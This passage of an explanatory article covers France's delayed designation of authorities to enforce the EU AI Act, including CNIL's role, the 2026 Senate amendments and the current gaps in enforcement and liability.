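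Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that the penalty is the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber called the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other parts of the drivers' complaint.

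The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main establishment investigates and the others cooperate. CNIL helped analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision. It would lead a similar case against a company based in France, such as the AI developer Mistral AI, and could fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

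CNIL lists the one-stop shop as a feature of the GDPR but not of the AI Act. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities check products on their own national markets. If software like Uber's counted as AI, it would probably fall under the Act's high-risk category for managing workers. From December 2027, CNIL could then examine how the software is used in France instead of passing the complaint to the Dutch authority.

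The possible penalties also differ. Under the GDPR, CNIL can order a company to change or stop its data processing. Under the AI Act, an authority can have a system withdrawn from the market, which affects every customer that uses it. The Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### CNIL as a fundamental-rights body

CNIL also has a role under Article 77 of the Act that does not depend on the scheme for dividing supervision. According to its annual report, CNIL officially became a fundamental-rights body in 2025, but its market surveillance powers still needed Parliament's approval. Only those powers would let it enforce the Act.

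The difference between CNIL's two roles would matter most for systems that another authority supervises. If CNIL suspected that a bank's credit score broke data protection law, it could use Article 77 to request the bank's AI documentation through ACPR. It could fine the bank under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. For a hiring tool, CNIL would hold both roles, so it would not need to ask another authority.

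According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the French Article 77 list as of June 2025 consisted of CNIL, DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, the independent ombudsman who handles discrimination complaints. The firm describes the list as provisional. CNIL's annual report confirms that CNIL is on it, but the other two names come only from Bird & Bird.

Three bodies is a small number by European standards. By 2 May 2025, 25 of the 27 member states had named a total of 210 bodies, an average of more than eight per country, according to the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2025).

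The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, is the only one of the three with no surveillance role in the scheme. It would have to request the developer's documents through CNIL to find out whether a hiring tool discriminates.

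## The formal designation: proposals, delay and legal effect

Sixteen months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, no French law designates the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act. On 3 December 2026, actuEL DJ reported that Parliament still had not adopted the bill to designate them, and that the government had introduced another. France settled the main question, whether CNIL should lead, more than a year ago. Most of the delay since then comes from how the government and Parliament have handled the legislation.

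### The case for CNIL as lead authority

CNIL was an early favourite for national AI supervisor. In a 2022 study on AI in public services, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government, recommended strengthening CNIL and giving it that role. The deputies Philippe Pradal and Stéphane Rambaud proposed something similar in a parliamentary report in February 2024.

In a joint statement in July 2024, Europe's data protection authorities, including CNIL, asked to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. They also wanted governments to consider them for the other Annex III uses, and said that a data protection authority with this job should also be the single point of contact.

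CNIL already knew how to investigate organisations that use people's data to make decisions about them, and a single lead authority would have given companies and the public one place to go. The Act allowed France to put CNIL in charge of everything, but CNIL would have had to learn about lifts and medical devices or keep consulting the regulators that already knew about them.

The government chose to use the existing regulators. *EU AI Act Implementation* points out that most companies would deal with an authority they already know, and that pooling technical experts would help authorities that struggle to recruit their own. CNIL still got most of what was recommended in the July 2024 statement. The main exception was the role of single point of contact, which went to DGCCRF.

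CNIL's role also came up in a separate bill on economic simplification. The Senate added a provision on CNIL and AI to Article 23, which was called premature in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. A joint committee of the two houses then agreed on a text, which came before the lower house in its *1re séance du 14 avril 2026* (2026). The simplification bill does not seem to have settled the designation, because the bill the government introduced in November 2026 again covers the AI Act.

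### The scheme and the first bill

DGE published the scheme on 9 September 2025, five weeks after the deadline. According to a note on DGCCRF and DGE's page, the scheme is subject to Parliament's acceptance "dans le cadre d'un projet de loi" (as part of a bill). It is therefore a statement of the government's intentions. Companies can use it to see which regulator to expect, but an inspector could not rely on it to demand a document or impose a fine.

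The government planned to designate the authorities in a DDADUE bill, a type of bill that adapts French law to many EU texts at once. The one it introduced in November 2025 was the fifth in five years and had 70 articles, on subjects from gas networks to fishing. An early version named the AI authorities, but the government removed those provisions before sending the bill to Parliament.

According to a headline in the news outlet Contexte, cited in *EU AI Act Implementation*, the reason was pressure from transposition deadlines, the dates by which a country must write EU directives into its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies without transposition, so the government apparently put the directives first. By then, however, the AI Act's own deadline for naming authorities had also passed.

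The remaining provision, Article 24, provided only that AI systems are subject to the AI Act, which they already were. In the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a summary of its work on the bill, the economic affairs committee wrote on 4 February that the government was due to fill the gap by amendment. The committee considered it essential that the full Senate debate how the authorities would share the work.

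Other AI provisions had been removed from the bill, but Article 63, on the surveillance of work equipment, still allowed officials to record breaches of the AI Act. Pascale Gruny, who reported on that part of the bill, told the Senate that this worried employers.

### The Senate debate of February 2026

The government restored the designations in thirteen amendments on 17 February 2026. According to the official summary of the debate, the Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026), it was responding to concerns raised by Marie-Lise Housseau, the senator responsible for the digital part of the bill, who had complained in committee about the empty Article 24. She told the Senate that the Act was partly in force but that France could not implement it without designated authorities.

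Most of the amendments followed the September scheme. They would let officials check AI in their own fields, with ANSM covering medical devices and ACPR covering credit and insurance decisions, for example. CNIL would also be able to impose penalties. Housseau called the system "complex but coherent" and expected CNIL to be ready quickly because it already had specialised AI staff.

Another amendment covered cases where two authorities pursue the same company, which the scheme had not addressed. It would let them exchange information so that they do not open parallel proceedings over the same facts. It would also give them a legal basis for calling on PEReN and ANSSI for technical help. The government planned to set out the details of coordination below the level of a statute.

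The Senate changed the plan in several places:

- **Transparency duties.** Arcom alone would enforce them. The scheme had Arcom share chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content with DGCCRF. The government left this to the Senate's judgement.
- **Fundamental-rights bodies.** The government wanted to set out their powers by ordinance, a text that ministers write with Parliament's permission. Housseau replied that such powers belong in a law, and told the government to bring amendments to the Assemblée nationale.
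- **Exchanges between CNIL and Arcom.** When CNIL consults Arcom, it would have to hand over the information Arcom needs, even if business secrecy or data protection would normally prevent this. The government asked for the withdrawal of this change, which it thought would be hard to interpret, but the Senate passed it.

The first change would remove one overlap in the scheme. It would also make Arcom solely responsible for duties that apply well beyond broadcasting and online platforms, for example to a shop's customer-service chatbot.

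Senators were unhappy with how the government had proceeded. Vincent Louault objected to having to vote on a dozen amendments without an impact assessment and called the method "lunaire" (roughly, absurd), but said he would vote for them. Catherine Morin-Desailly, who sits on CNIL's college, regretted seeing the proposals so late. She asked where the authorities would find the money and whether the amendments took account of the changes to the AI Act that the EU was then negotiating.

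Sébastien Martin, the minister present, could not answer the last question because negotiations were still under way. He said designating the authorities required a law and blamed the budget debates for the delay. On funding, he offered only the prospect of sharing resources, for instance through PEReN and ANSSI.

Thomas Dossus objected to splitting enforcement among about fifteen authorities, which he thought outsiders would find impossible to follow. He asked whether a single new authority would have been better. His own amendment proposed five: CNIL for personal data, DGCCRF for consumers, DGE for business use, Arcom for content and platforms, and the telecoms regulator Arcep for digital infrastructure and services.

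The list is easier to remember, but it would not remove the overlaps. A hiring tool is a business use of personal data, so both DGE and CNIL could claim authority over it. The list would also make DGE an enforcer. Because DGE's job is to help French companies grow, this would make the independence objection much stronger. Dossus withdrew the amendment but maintained that a sector-by-sector approach would soon reach its limits with a technology used everywhere.

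The Senate passed all thirteen government amendments that day. It adopted the whole bill at first reading on 18 February (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026, cover).

### Two unfinished bills

The Assemblée nationale then had to examine the bill. This could have moved quickly, because the government had chosen the accelerated procedure, under which a joint committee can settle remaining differences after one reading in each house. But the agenda to 20 November, which the Assemblée nationale (2026) set on 27 October, did not include the bill and gave most of the time to the 2027 budget.

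Meanwhile, the EU finished amending the AI Act. Parts of what the Senate had voted for were out of date by the summer, as Morin-Desailly had feared. For example, the February amendments came before the ban on nudification apps and the new procedure for fundamental-rights bodies.

On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented a new DDADUE bill to the cabinet, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). The bill has 52 articles, and actuEL DJ lists the AI Act among its subjects. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, includes an opinion from the Conseil d'État and an impact assessment, which Louault had found missing in February. The file shows no debate or vote in Parliament yet.

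actuEL DJ calls the new bill's future uncertain. France elects a president in spring 2027, which leaves little parliamentary time before the campaign. The government could still ask the Assemblée nationale to take up the older bill, but the deputies would have to update its AI provisions first.

### How other countries compare

In April 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact had no entry for France. The missing entry alone is weak evidence of delay, because the Commission was still examining notifications from member states. Germany's entry was blank too, although the Bundesnetzagentur publishes its own guidance on the role.

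Italy's entry was its national cybersecurity agency. In September 2025, the Italian parliament passed an AI law that gave most of the work to that agency and the government's digital agency. This model is much more centralised than the French one, which might suggest that France is late because it chose so many authorities.

Ireland also spread supervision across many existing regulators, yet it has an entry on the list: the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. An Irish minister can designate authorities by signing regulations, while the French government says it needs a law. Ireland's contact point, as a minister, is even closer to politics than DGCCRF is.

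Infringement proceedings over the missed deadline could lead to a judgment from the EU's Court of Justice and eventually to financial penalties. The proceedings would put pressure on the state but would not give French inspectors new powers in the meantime.

### Can anyone fine a company in France?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so its duties bind companies in France even before Parliament acts. An employer in Lyon, for example, has had to comply with the ban on emotion recognition at work since February 2025. The transparency duties that Wery describes have applied in France and the rest of the EU since August 2026.

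Penalties, however, depend on national rules. French constitutional law requires a statute to define punishments, including fines imposed by administrative bodies. Since no statute yet gives CNIL, DGCCRF or Arcom the power to punish breaches of the AI Act, none of them can do so without legal risk.

There may be a way around this for Annex I products, where the Act's default is the existing regulator. ANSM could argue that it is already responsible for AI in medical devices. But one of the February amendments was meant to give ANSM's inspectors that power, which suggests that the government did not think they had it. A company fined without a law granting that power would have a good chance of overturning the fine in court.

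Companies in France can still face some fines under the Act. The AI Office gets its powers from EU law, so it can penalise a French developer of a general-purpose model even if France has not designated its authorities. A French company that sells an AI system in Italy is also subject to enforcement by the Italian authorities for that system.

A future French law probably could not be used to punish everything that happened before it, because French law does not apply new or harsher penalties, including administrative fines, to past conduct. A company that used a prohibited system in 2025 would probably escape a fine under the Act if it stopped before the law took effect, but not if it carried on afterwards.

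The delay also blocks some of the Act's procedures. French authorities cannot formally refer a case to the AI Office because the request has to go through a single point of contact, which France has not named. Fundamental-rights bodies such as the Défenseur des droits now need a market surveillance authority to obtain a developer's documents for them, but no French body yet holds that position under the Act.

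### What authorities and courts can already do

Where an AI system uses personal data, CNIL can act under the GDPR, as the Dutch authority did against Uber. For the employer using emotion-reading software, the main difference is that CNIL would have to prove a GDPR breach, for instance that the employer had no valid legal basis for processing the data or collected more than it needed. Under the AI Act, it would be enough to show that the software infers workers' emotions and that no exception applies.

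DGCCRF can still act against false claims about AI products. Regulators of medical devices, toys and lifts can also order a dangerous product off the market under the rules they already enforce, whether or not AI causes the danger.

The largest current gap is in transparency. Suppose a company publishes an AI-generated video of people who do not exist, without the marking that the Act requires. There may be no personal data for CNIL to protect, and if the video isn't selling anything, DGCCRF would struggle to treat it as a misleading commercial practice. Arcom is the obvious authority for such a case, but it cannot yet enforce the Act's transparency duties.

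The delay has less effect on high-risk systems for now, because the duties for hiring tools, credit scoring and other Annex III uses begin only in December 2027. If Parliament still has not acted by then, the enforcement gap will be much wider. CNIL could check how an employer handles applicants' data, but it would have no power under the Act to make the vendor correct a poorly tested system.

Courts don't need to wait for the designation. Under Article 1240 of the French civil code, anyone who causes harm through a fault must compensate the victim, and a breach of the AI Act could count as a fault. Agent Liability, a website for companies that operate AI systems, says this liability already applies. A competitor could also sue, arguing that a company gained an unfair advantage by ignoring the Act.

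The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it is a directive, so a victim who sues a company has to rely on the French law that transposes it.

Victims would have difficulty proving their case. A rejected job applicant would have to show that the hiring software was faulty and that the fault harmed them, usually without knowing how it ranked the candidates. A judge can order the company to hand over documents before a trial, but the applicant must first give a good reason for the request and pay a lawyer to file it. Even if the applicant wins, the court can award compensation but cannot impose the AI Act's administrative fines.
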